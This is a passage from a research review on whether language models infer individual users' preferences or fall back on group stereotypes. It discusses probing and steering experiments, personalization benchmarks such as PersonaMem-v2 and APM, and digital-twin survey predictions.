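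A model does not necessarily use all the information that a probe can find in it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws a parallel with human vision. Researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a well-known example involving a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Probes could recover the positions of the pieces from the model's hidden states. Researchers then altered those states and checked whether the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The equivalent for chatbots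 is steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction, such as a probe's weights for one answer, to the hidden state while the model writes its reply.

### Hobbies, food and the inferred user

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) designed their conversations to avoid the problem with the dashboard's training data, where users' attributes came through mainly as stereotypes. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, so they knew exactly what each user had revealed. Users opened with either a plain greeting or a statement about themselves, such as that they were 16 years old. They then asked for advice over six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends and family. Some conversations used neutral topics, such as bread or watching films, while others used topics stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup for Asian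 users or beer for men.

They measured three things in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B:

- **Probes.** They trained linear probes on the opening messages alone, with an extra "no information" answer for plain greetings, then applied them later in the conversation.
- **Surprisal.** They added the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or race, age and so on) and recorded how improbable the model found each possible continuation. The group with the lowest surprisal is the one the model considers most likely.
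- **Answers.** They asked the model directly, as in "What is my race?", and indirectly, as in a request for a story about the user attending a festival from their culture. Then they counted the answers that named only the group in question.

When the user hadn't stated a group, the models rarely named one if asked directly, but the other measures often shifted towards the stereotyped group. The table compares conversations about neutral and stereotyped topics after six rounds.

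| Model | Stereotyped group | Probe predicts that group: neutral → stereotyped | Indirect answers name that group: neutral → stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Asian | 7.4% → 98.8% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Gemma | Hispanic | 0.0% → 89.0% | 0.0% → 1.1% |
| Llama | Asian | 0.0% → 24.6% | 2.1% → 25.8% |
| Llama | Hispanic | 0.0% → 53.8% | 0.0% → 34.3% |
| OLMo | Asian | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.9% → 4.5% |
| OLMo | Hispanic | 0.0% → 5.4% | 0.0% → 0.6% |

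The probes found the strongest signal in Gemma, but Llama's answers changed far more. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counted only explicit mentions of a group. For example, Gemma sometimes set its festival story at Lunar New Year without calling the user Asian. Still, ranking the models by their probe scores would have given the wrong order for how much their answers changed.

In another set of conversations, the user stated one identity and then talked about topics associated with a different one. The probe's classification sometimes matched the topics rather than the stated identity, even though a person's own statement is much better evidence of their gender. When women discussed stereotypically male topics with Llama, the probe classified them as male 38.6% of the time. When non-binary users discussed such topics with Gemma, the probe predicted "male" 56.4% of the time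 and "non-binary" 27.4% of the time.

The answers suggest that these two cases differ. When the woman asked Llama what her gender was, it answered correctly 97.6% of the time and never said she was male. So Llama could still use what she had told it, and the probe may have been picking up the maleness of the topics rather than a belief about the user. Gemma's errors affected its behaviour more. For those non-binary users, indirect answers that named only the male group rose from 3.1% to 23.4%, so a group prior partly displaced what the users had said about themselves.

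The exact probe figures may be unreliable, because Neplenbroek and colleagues trained the probes on short introductions and then used them on long conversations about food and hobbies. The readings for Gemma drifted even on neutral topics, and its age probe settled on "child". Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested how well similar probes work on real conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, probes trained on explicit statements about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar statements, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations, where they had to match the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user.

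Holmov and colleagues therefore trained on real conversations from the start. One copy of a model reads a conversation, and their method compresses that copy's hidden state into 128 numbers. They insert the numbers into a second copy that hasn't seen the conversation, and adjust the compression until the second copy gives the same answers about the user as a copy that has read it. The 128 numbers contain much of what the model needs to describe its user, and researchers can edit them.

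In Llama 3.1 8B, the edits changed 78% of the model's answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. They weren't very precise, since they also changed 37% of answers about other attributes. In one illustration, lowering the user's inferred income led the model to recommend cheaper travel, so information about the user can affect what a model recommends.

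Neplenbroek and colleagues also used steering to correct the models when topics clashed with the user's stated identity. After steering towards the stated group, that group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, and the models mentioned it more often in their answers. When the user hadn't stated a group, steering towards "no information" made indirect answers name the stereotyped group even more often.

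These experiments are good evidence that models hold information about their users and that it can affect their answers. But that information is mostly about the categories users belong to. The 13 attributes that Holmov and colleagues chose include gender, continent and education, along with a few broader traits such as interaction style. Neplenbroek and colleagues chose their topics because they are associated with groups. A model that infers "probably Hispanic" from a favourite food and then recommends what it associates with Hispanic users has applied a group prior. A separate test, with users who differ from their group, is needed to find out whether this helps or hurts them.

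### Decoding an intent and acting on it

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, probed for something closer to a want, namely whether a person sharing something they made hopes for recognition or criticism. Kwon wrote pairs of messages that end identically, for example with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one version, the sender first says that they rarely share their work but are proud of this piece. In the other, they first ask for blunt criticism. The probe reads the model's hidden state just before it starts its reply.

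Kwon used eight phrasings of each intent, training the probe on seven and testing it on the eighth, to stop it from just learning the words. A classifier that only counted words scored 48%, no better than chance. The probe scored 100% on all six models, which came from the Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Llama families. It also scored 99% on versions of two of the models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so those versions must have learned from ordinary text to represent the difference between the intents.

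All six models represented the intent, but three of them often failed to act on it. The table gives the share of 60 recognition-seeking messages that each model answered without offering unrequested feedback.

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
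| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The steering direction came from the weights of a probe trained to tell the two intents apart. It clearly reduced the unrequested feedback in the first three models. The other three gave little unrequested feedback to begin with. For two of the Qwen models, Kwon also tried 48 random directions of the same size, and none had as large an effect.

The intent also became decodable at earlier layers than those where steering had a clear effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the probe was 74% accurate at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. Steering at layer 24 barely changed the replies, but at layer 28 it removed unrequested feedback altogether. In Llama, the probe was 99% accurate by layer 10, and steering first had a clear effect at layer 14. Kwon points out that the same delay is common for information that models do act on, and there was no comparison with such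 a case, so the delay doesn't show that the models detect the intent and then lose it before replying.

Kwon's steering also reduced feedback to people who had asked for blunt criticism. The share who got any fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. A model that understood each sender better would have kept criticising those who asked for it. The steering direction was almost unrelated geometrically to the direction for giving feedback, but at full strength it still made the models give everyone the response that recognition-seekers wanted. On Qwen2.5-3B, an explicit prompt about the sender's intent worked nearly as well as steering, raising the success rate from 65% to 93%, while a vague prompt to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

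A wrong reply doesn't prove that the model ignored what it had represented, either. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a case in which the correct answer always affects a model's final scores, but never enough to become its output. Similarly, in the Denver example, one two-stop booking shifted the odds but didn't change the flight chosen, so a researcher who looked only at that choice would wrongly conclude that the booking wasn't used.

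The models in this experiment are small and far less capable than today's best models, and models' tendency to offer unrequested feedback may well have changed since. Researchers outside the companies can't run the same probes on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, so they can't check whether the layer-by-layer results carry over.

The test's larger limit, for the question of whose wants a model infers, is that the intent came from the message. The sender said, in effect, "I want criticism", and the model represented this. Two senders who typed the same message would produce exactly the same hidden state. In terms of Bayes' rule, the test covers how words bear on intent, but not what this person was likely to want before writing anything.

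Kwon also tested messages that only implied the intent. For example, a sender might mention that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests they want appreciation, or that it is for a portfolio, which suggests they want criticism. The probe decoded the implied intent with 87% to 95% accuracy, compared with 65% for counting words. But the correct answer in this experiment is what most people would want in that situation. Someone who needs to hear about a flaw in the present before their mother's birthday is atypical, so a model that understood them would be marked wrong.

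### What a probe would have to show

Two 52-year-old frequent flyers from Dallas might both type the Denver request, though their past bookings show that one likes extra stops and the other dislikes them. To show that the language model represents the particular requester, a probe would have to predict each traveller's preference from the model's hidden state while it processes the request. The probe would also have to work for travellers who weren't in the probe's training data, because otherwise it might only have memorised a few people.

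Garg's method offers a way to score this:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor would be how well the request and the group description predict the preference, and the ceiling would be how well they predict it once the personal history is added. With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, a probe score of 0.6 would mean that the hidden state captures only a quarter of what the history adds. If the floor were 0.1 instead, the same score would mean that it captures 62.5%. If the target is how far each traveller differs from the group average, the group description predicts nothing and the floor drops to about zero. Using that target corresponds to measuring distinctive accuracy relative to the group.

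The baseline for this purpose shouldn't include the personal history. A model has used information about the individual if that information changes its guess. For example, a model that reads "I always want two stops" in an old message and books accordingly has done this, even if a word count could have found the same sentence.

For that reason, decoding the traveller's preference wouldn't be enough. Editing the model's representation of that preference should also change the probability that it books a flight with stops, and a large enough edit should change the booking itself. The edit shouldn't change the model's view of the traveller's income, or make it book a flight with two changes for travellers who have asked for a direct one. The leakage that Holmov and colleagues measured and the side effect in Kwon's experiment suggest that such a selective edit will be hard to make. Probes of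 models' beliefs in a flight-recommendation task, discussed below with learning from past choices, come closer to such a test because they test for one traveller's preferences.

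## Tests with users who want something unusual for people like them

Researchers can also test whether a language model infers what a particular user wants or assumes what the user's group usually wants by giving it users whose wants are unusual for their group. A model that relies on the group should do well with typical wants and badly with unusual ones, while a model that relies on what each user has revealed should do about equally well with both, as long as the clues are equally strong.

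### Simulated users who go against type

In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built such a test around 1,000 simulated users. OpenAI's GPT-5 generated a profile and a list of preferences for each user. Some preferences were stereotypical for someone with that profile, some anti-stereotypical and some neutral. *SubtleMemory* (2026), which reuses the data, shows one user's list. The stereotypical preferences include spicy jollof rice and traditional Nigerian holiday celebrations. The anti-stereotypical ones include Scandinavian-inspired home design, indie folk music and Nordic noir detective series. The neutral ones include science fiction novels and crosswords.

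To check the labels, Jiang and colleagues showed GPT-5 only a preference and asked what sort of person would hold it. They then compared GPT-5's guess with the user's actual profile.

The users rarely say outright what they like. GPT-5 turned each preference into a short conversation about something else, such as a request to polish an email that reveals what the user eats. Jiang and colleagues joined these conversations into histories of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A longer version, of up to 128,000 tokens, adds unrelated help with code and mathematics. At the end of the history, the user makes a new request and the model being tested chooses among four replies. All four are reasonable but only one suits this user, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

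Jiang and colleagues kept a question only if a chatbot couldn't answer it correctly without the history. This filter removes questions that a model could answer by correctly guessing what most people would want. It probably doesn't remove questions that a model could answer by stereotyping the user, because a stereotype only helps a model that knows which group the user belongs to. So the benchmark is better suited to detecting whether models rely on stereotypes than to measuring whether they default to what most people would want.

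They tested six OpenAI models, including GPT-5-Chat, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The table gives averages over all six models and both history lengths.

| Preference | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical for the user | 48.9% | ±5.7 |
| Neutral | 41.6% | ±3.3 |
| Anti-stereotypical for the user | 33.0% | ±5.0 |
| The user's own | 42.1% | ±4.9 |
| Somebody else's | 17.5% | ±11.7 |

Jiang and colleagues take the first three rows as a sign that models rely on population priors rather than individual behaviour. But the models can't have relied on priors alone, because a model that always chose the most stereotypical reply would rarely be right about anti-stereotypical preferences, and 33.0% is still better than blind guessing.

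The last row covers a different mistake. People sometimes paste in a message that a friend or colleague wrote, and a model may treat the preferences in it as the user's. Random guessing would get 25% of these questions right, but the models averaged 17.5%. This suggests that they often used the preference but attributed it to the wrong person. The figure varied a lot, so this explanation is tentative. If it's right, the models both neglect evidence about the user and mistake other people's preferences for the user's.

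### Other explanations for the gap

The phrase "population priors" is a little misleading. Indie folk and Nordic noir are ordinary tastes among people who use English-language chatbots, and are unusual only given the user's background. A model that assumed every user wants what most people want would have no reason to do worse on them than on jollof rice, and might do better. The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences is therefore evidence of a group prior, an assumption that users want what is typical of people with their background.

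A model can apply a group prior only if it knows which group the user belongs to. It could infer this from the conversations, but the histories in the multiple-choice test also contained messages that described the user's persona to the model. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) left these messages out when it repeated the test. If the models in the original test saw them, they didn't have to infer the user's background.

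The gap could also arise without any influence from priors, if the hints are weaker for anti-stereotypical preferences. The three scores fit either explanation. Suppose the models spotted the hint for 22% of preferences of every kind and guessed the rest. If stereotypes made those guesses right 34% of the time for stereotypical preferences, 25% for neutral ones and 14% for anti-stereotypical ones, the models would score 48.5%, 41.5% and 32.9%, almost exactly their actual scores. They would score about the same if they spotted the hint 32%, 22% and 11% of the time and guessed at random otherwise.

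Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 1,000 preferences from 50 of the PersonaMem-v2 users in two ways. They asked the model a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and in a separate session gave it a task in which the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. They also varied how the user revealed the preference. The user either stated it outright, mentioned it in passing (these were the original PersonaMem-v2 conversations), or implied it without naming it.

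Without a history, the models answered fewer than 3% of the direct questions correctly. With one, they recalled the different kinds of preference about equally often, which is evidence against the idea that anti-stereotypical hints are weaker. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the comparison appears to average over all three kinds of hint. GPT-4o-mini recalled 83.7% of preferences that users stated outright but only 9.1% of those they mentioned in passing, so the average could easily hide a difference among the passing mentions.

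Feng and colleagues also measured how often a model acted on the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on stereotypical preferences more often than on anti-stereotypical ones. Weak hints can't easily explain that gap, because the model had already shown that it could recall the preferences. When the same model ran inside memory systems, which store earlier conversations and retrieve what seems relevant, the pattern reversed. The preferences and tasks were the same, so the anti-stereotypical ones can't simply have been harder to act on. GPT-4o-mini seems to have relied more on the group prior when it had to find the personal evidence in a long history than when a memory system retrieved that evidence.

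GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones did much better overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall, compared with 16.3% for GPT-4o-mini. When users mentioned a preference in passing, Claude recalled it 49.0% of the time and took it into account in 42.7% of the tasks. But Feng and colleagues discuss the contrast between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences only for GPT-4o-mini and the memory systems built on it, so it is unclear whether newer models have the same weakness.

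Even a model that weighed everything correctly would show some gap, because a weak hint shouldn't outweigh a strong group prior, just as one two-stop booking wasn't enough to change the flight to Denver. PersonaMem-v2 doesn't measure how strong each hint is, so we can't tell from its scores whether the models rely too heavily on stereotypes.

Another problem is that GPT-5 both wrote and checked the dataset, so "anti-stereotypical" means that GPT-5 associates the preference with a different sort of person. The six models tested probably share many of these associations, since three were versions of GPT-5 and the other three came from the same company. Models with different associations might show a smaller gap. The labels also don't come from a survey of real people, and Nordic noir may be more popular among people with Nigerian roots than GPT-5's labels suggest. If so, the models would still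 be relying on a group prior, but a wrong one, and some users labeled atypical would be typical of their group.

### What training a small model achieved

Jiang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. They took Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it first on example answers and then with reinforcement fine-tuning. In the second stage, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Four-fifths of the questions were multiple choice. The rest required written replies, which three copies of GPT-5-Chat scored.

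They also trained a version that answers from a summary of the user alone. It reads the user's history in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and rewrites the summary after each chunk, keeping it within 2,048 tokens. The model writes the summary before it sees the user's question, so it has to learn which facts about a person are likely to matter.

| Model | Multiple choice | Written replies |
|---|---|---|
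| GPT-5-Chat | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement fine-tuning | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to keep notes | 55.2% | 60.7% |

A small model beat a far larger one at picking up hints about its users, which suggests that much of the larger model's weakness comes from its training rather than a basic limit. Some of the improvement may be specific to this dataset. GPT-5-Chat supplied rewards for the written replies during training and also graded them in the test, so the small model may partly have learned to write replies that GPT-5-Chat scores highly. The multiple-choice gain is more convincing, and none of the training users appeared in the test. But GPT-5 wrote both the training and test conversations, so the small model could have learned how GPT-5 tends to write hints.

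Jiang and colleagues give only overall accuracy after training, so their results don't show whether the gain extends to atypical users. The trained model's eight-point advantage over GPT-5-Chat could come from getting more anti-stereotypical preferences right, or from getting better at recognising a user's group and applying the stereotype. The summaries are more encouraging. One that they print describes a user who has a mild pollen allergy, likes photography in shaded parks and avoids grassy areas. These details are specific to one person, but they don't show how the model would treat someone whose tastes clash with their background.

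### Preferences assigned at random

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) built a benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping (*APM*), that links users' traits to their preferences at random, so stereotypes are useless for predicting what a user wants. It uses ten traits that affect how users write, such as being enthusiastic, anxious or verbose, and ten stylistic properties of replies, such as being persuasive, gentle or casual. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive replies in one run and replies that aren't gentle in the next. The users never state these preferences. A language model rewrites ordinary prompts to sound like each user, and for a new user, a personalization method sees only these rewritten prompts.

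The random links also address a problem in grading. Researchers often have a language model judge how well a reply suits a user, and such judges are easy to fool. Spohn and colleagues told Qwen3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about them. When the judge had no information about the user either, its average rating for personalization rose from 1.90 to 8.89 on a ten-point scale. The effect was smaller when the judge had a description of a user, but the rating still more than doubled, from 0.81 to 1.78. The judge's rating of the replies' general quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46.

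In the benchmark itself, the judge never rates personalization. It only rates how far a reply has each of the ten properties, and a formula combines the ratings:

preferences = C × traits

score = sum over all properties of (preference for the property × judge's rating of it)

A user's traits form a list of numbers, each +1 if the user has the trait, −1 if the user has its opposite, and 0 if the trait doesn't apply. The random table C turns traits into preferences, and a positive preference means the user likes the property.

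Spohn and colleagues prove that a model that ignores the user's history has an expected score of exactly zero. Multiplied out, the score is a sum of terms of the form

(entry of C) × (trait) × (judge's rating)

The experimenters draw C without looking at the users, prompts or replies, so each entry of C is independent of the other two factors. The average of each term is therefore the average of the entry times the average of the product of the other two factors. Each entry is as likely to be positive as negative and averages zero, so every term and the sum also average zero.

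The judge's biases cancel out on average. If it gives every reply a 9 for persuasiveness, the model gains 9 points in runs where enthusiastic users want persuasion and loses 9 in the equally common runs where they want the opposite. A model that reads the history but relies only on ordinary stereotypes, such as that anxious people like gentle replies, also averages zero because it has no information about C.

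Spohn and colleagues then compared three ways of personalising replies. All three could learn from 4,000 training users' simulated reactions to various replies before being tested on 1,000 new users.

Routing tests each property on each training user with two replies, one that has the property and one that avoids it, and records which property makes the biggest difference. A small classifier learns to predict that property from the user's earlier prompts. For a new user, the classifier's prediction becomes an instruction to the language model, such as "be persuasive". Retrieval finds the three training users who seem most similar to the new user and shows the language model which replies they liked and disliked, or a summary of their preferences. Prompt optimization compresses the user's earlier prompts into a list of numbers that goes in front of the new request, and trains the language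 model to respond to the list.

The results are ratios of wins to losses, where a win is a user whose personalised reply scored higher than an unpersonalised one, and ties don't count. The figures are for users with one trait and two earlier prompts, averaged over ten random tables.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Retrieval with example replies | 0.99 | 1.17 |
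| Retrieval with summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Prompt optimization | 1.00 | – |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| True preference supplied | 1.64 | 2.88 |

The unpersonalised models had ratios close to 1, as the theory predicts. Routing was clearly the best method. With a ratio of 1.79, it won 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties, while supplying the user's true preference won 74%. Retrieval helped only the larger model, and only slightly.

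### Whether routing models individuals

Routing succeeded where stereotypes couldn't help, but everything it learned about C came from the 4,000 other users. A new user's history in this benchmark contains only prompts, which show how the user writes but not which replies the user liked. A method with no information about C averages zero, however carefully it analyzes that history. Routing's success therefore doesn't show that it modelled individual users.

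The model learned a rule such as "in this population, people who write enthusiastically like persuasive replies". This is a group prior, which differs from a stereotype only in where it came from and in being accurate for these users. Its accuracy also depended on learning from many other people. The win-loss ratio dropped from 1.79 with 4,000 training users to 1.23 with 500.

The benchmark also contains no users who are atypical for their group. Each user has one of ten traits, in one of two directions, so there are only 20 kinds of user, and all users of the same kind have identical preferences. Giving each user two traits raises the number of kinds to 180, and routing still achieved a ratio of 1.68, but users of the same kind still have identical preferences. Subtracting the group's average preference from each user's own, as the measure of distinctive accuracy does, would leave nothing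 to predict.

The system has to work out what kind of person is writing, and it did better when it had seen more of the user's earlier prompts. The win-loss ratio was 1.52 with one earlier prompt, 1.79 with two and 2.21 with four. However, routing uses this evidence about the user only to choose which group prior to apply. That could be very useful in a real product, but it would still fail the enthusiastic user who hates being persuaded.

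The benchmark is weak evidence that language models themselves can learn an unfamiliar link between traits and wants. In routing, a separate classifier inferred the user's preference, and the language model only followed an instruction. In retrieval, the language model had to infer the preference itself from what similar users liked, and its results improved only a little.

With a small change, the experiment could test individual modelling. The experimenters could draw a new table C for every user and let the model see how that user reacted to earlier replies. Other users' reactions would then be useless, and by the same proof, only a method that learned from this user's own reactions could average more than zero. Experiments on Bayesian teaching, discussed below, come closer to this because the model learns from one person's choices.

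### Simulated users and real ones

Every user in PersonaMem-v2 and APM is fictional, which is normal in the field. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalization from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. Eighteen used synthetic users, and only two ran studies with real end users.

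Balepur and colleagues built a research assistant to find out what such tests miss. It reads papers a scientist has chosen, writes a profile of that scientist, and suggests ways to tailor its reports. It did well in the usual kind of evaluation, with simulated users and language-model judges. The team then watched 21 computer science researchers use it in 90-minute interviews. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints about the rest included nine common problems that hadn't appeared in the earlier evaluation.

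Some of these problems reflect group priors. In 12.8% of the profile statements that users disliked, the assistant had presented a convention of the field, such as listing a paper's contributions, as a fact about the person. In another 17.9%, it had applied something true of some of a researcher's papers to the researcher in general. Tests with simulated users can't detect either error. For example, if a language model judges the profile by comparing it with the papers, a statement that fits every computer scientist will look accurate.

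Balepur and colleagues then had four language models predict which outputs the researchers would like. The models had the researcher's papers, an explanation of each problem and six worked examples. There were two liked outputs for every disliked one, so the default-only policy of always predicting "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four models did significantly better, even with all that information about the researcher. The test was deliberately hard, because one of the two liked outputs was the one most similar in style to the disliked one. The models also hadn't been trained for this task, and trained ones might do better.

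In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) compared synthetic and real data more directly. They had Llama 3.3 70B list facts about users from synthetic and real conversations. Human annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations. In more than half of the doubtful cases, the model had generalised too far. For example, it concluded from one translation request that a user was learning French. In other cases, it mistook the content of a task for information about the user, such as when it credited someone with five years of marketing experience because of a fictional cover letter. The low score in PersonaMem-v2 for distinguishing the user's preferences from other people's seems to reflect the same weakness.

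Newer models also labeled personal information as relevant more often than people did. Given a request and a fact about the user, each of three annotators labeled the fact relevant about 20% of the time, while five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so 40% to 60% of the time. The models' labels agreed with one another much more than with the annotators' labels. This is a problem for datasets such as PersonaMem-v2, where the quality checks were votes by copies of a single model, because models can agree by making the same mistakes.

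Even when the models received only facts that most annotators had considered relevant, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than generic ones. Every judge model rated the personalised replies more favourably than the annotators did. Several open models rated a reply higher when it explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but the annotators did not. Spohn and colleagues had found much the same when they told a model to pretend that it knew the user.

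However, Zhang and colleagues' annotators hadn't written the conversations themselves, so they too had to rely on their idea of what most people in the user's position would like. If a user had unusual taste in replies, the annotators would probably have marked the right reply as wrong. Balepur and colleagues avoided this by having each researcher judge their own results, but 21 computer scientists are a narrow group.

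These findings make the absolute scores in PersonaMem-v2 hard to apply to real people. Their effect on the 16-point gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences is less clear. If real conversations contain weaker or messier clues, a model has more reason to fall back on the group prior, and the gap could be larger. But an unusual taste in PersonaMem-v2 is one item on a list, while a real person who loves Nordic noir may have lived in Copenhagen or married a Dane. They will probably mention it, which would make them easier to understand. Measuring the gap on real people requires their own answers, which studies of digital twins use.

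## Tests of predicting a particular person's answers

A digital twin predicts a real person's answers from their earlier ones, and researchers can check its predictions by asking that person the same questions. Testing against a real person avoids the main weakness of simulated users, whose tastes depend on what another language model predicts is typical of someone like them.

The method can also separate the three levels of prior. Researchers can tell the model nothing about the person, then only the person's demographic details, then everything on record. If the predictions improve with the demographic details but no further with the full record, the model has learned about the group. A further improvement with the full record suggests it has learned something about the individual.

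Predicting someone's survey answers differs from interpreting their request. In terms of Bayes' rule, these experiments test only P(intent | person), what the model expects of someone before they have asked for anything, because the experimenter words the questions and the wording contains no clue about what the person wants. Many survey questions also aren't about wants. For example, a model that accurately simulates someone who knows little about hotel surcharges should get questions about surcharges wrong, but if that person asked an assistant about surcharges, they would want the right answer.

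Poor survey predictions therefore don't prove that a model would misread a carefully worded request. They matter more for requests like the Denver one, where the wording doesn't settle what the person wants and the model has to rely on its prior.

### Nineteen studies of digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Columbia University, ran the test on a large scale in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which reports 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. The 1,784 American participants had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic choices and background, which took almost two and a half hours on average. The new studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and sharing news.

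For each participant, the team gave GPT-4.1 the whole record, about 128,000 characters, and then the new questions. They compared its answers with those it gave when it had only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, with those it gave when it had no personal information, and with random answers.

They scored the answers in two ways. The first is accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (length of the scale)

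If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The second measure is the correlation across people, calculated for each outcome and then averaged. It measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
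| None (model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

With the full record, the model's accuracy was 0.748, only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers score. The model scored 0.105 higher than random answers even without knowing anything about the person. Adding the rest of the record to the demographic facts raised accuracy by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

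The correlations are more encouraging. They come closer to measuring distinctive accuracy, because a model that gives everyone the same answer to the same question scores zero. (The model with no personal information scored above zero only because some participants saw different versions of a question.) The rise from 0.145 to 0.197 means that the record gave the model some information about individuals beyond their demographics, but not much. The share of the variation between people that the predictions can account for, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 2% to about 4%.

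### How correlation can rise while accuracy stands still

Peng and colleagues explain the difference between the two measures with an example. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel a lack of control, on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4.

1. With demographics only, both twins answer 3. Each is 1 point off, so the accuracy is 0.833. The twins' answers don't differ, so they contain no information about which person feels less in control.
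2. With the full record, the twins answer 3 and 5. Each is still 1 point off, so the accuracy is still 0.833. But the twins are now in the right order and the right distance apart, so the correlation is perfect.

In the second step, the model correctly predicts how the two people differ but puts both too high on the scale, an error in what Cronbach called elevation. Something similar happened in one of the 19 studies with a real outcome, also about lack of control. The full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

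The flat accuracy in the table also has a simpler explanation. A weak correlation can't improve accuracy much, even if the model gets the general level right. When answers follow a bell curve and the predictions are unbiased and sensibly scaled, the average error is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. As the correlation rises from 0.145 to 0.197, this factor falls from 0.989 to 0.980. An average error of 0.254 would therefore fall to about 0.252, and accuracy would rise by 0.002, as the team found. The flat accuracy is roughly what one would expect from such a small rise in correlation, so it isn't separate evidence that the model ignored the record.

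An assistant needs to accurately estimate both what the average user wants and how each user differs from that average. Suppose it correctly estimates that the status collector values direct flights $100 less than the average traveller does, but overestimates by $60 what everyone would pay to avoid a stop. It would estimate that a direct flight is worth $20 to her instead of −$40, and book it. A developer could correct this kind of error by surveying a small sample of users, because the error is the same for everybody. Mistakes about how users differ are harder to fix, because the developer needs better information about each user.

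### Whether the default pulls too hard

Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins shrink too far towards the base model's own answers, partly because the twins' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. They also measured the average distance between sets of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full-record twins' answers were 0.252 from those of the people they represented, 0.175 from those of the model with no personal information, and only 0.132 from those of the demographics-only twins.

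Neither finding proves that models give the default too much weight. By Cronbach's rule, predictions that correlate 0.2 with the truth should vary only a fifth as much as people's actual answers. Even if a guesser weighed weak evidence perfectly, its answers would vary less than people's on nearly every outcome and would be much closer to the default than to people's actual answers.

The team suggests that future twins' answers should vary as much as people's do. That makes sense for simulating a population, but it could make guesses about a particular person worse. With a correlation of 0.197, matching people's variation would make the expected squared error about 60% higher than giving everyone the correct average answer. Even the amount of variation that minimizes the error would make it only 4% lower than giving everyone that average.

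Comparing the twins with an ordinary statistical model gives better evidence of how much information the language model missed. For 106 of the outcomes, the team trained a statistical model on some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict the other participants' answers. Even when it was trained on 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given nobody's answers to the new questions, did as well as the statistical model did when trained on about 180 people. So the language model missed some of the useful information in the records, but the records seem to have had limited value for predicting these answers.

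The default was also wrong in places. The shrinkage formula pulls estimates towards the population average, whereas the twins seem to have been pulled towards GPT-4.1's own answers, which can differ a lot from that average. For a typical outcome, the twins' average was about a third of a standard deviation away from the people's average. The twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They also tended to answer correctly factual questions that people got wrong.

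Twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people whose political views or religious attendance weren't moderate. The lower accuracy for people with strong views may partly be because a cautious guess near the middle of a scale is further from an answer at the end than from one near the middle. That doesn't obviously explain the differences by education and income. The team suspects that the model's training text represents some groups better than others.

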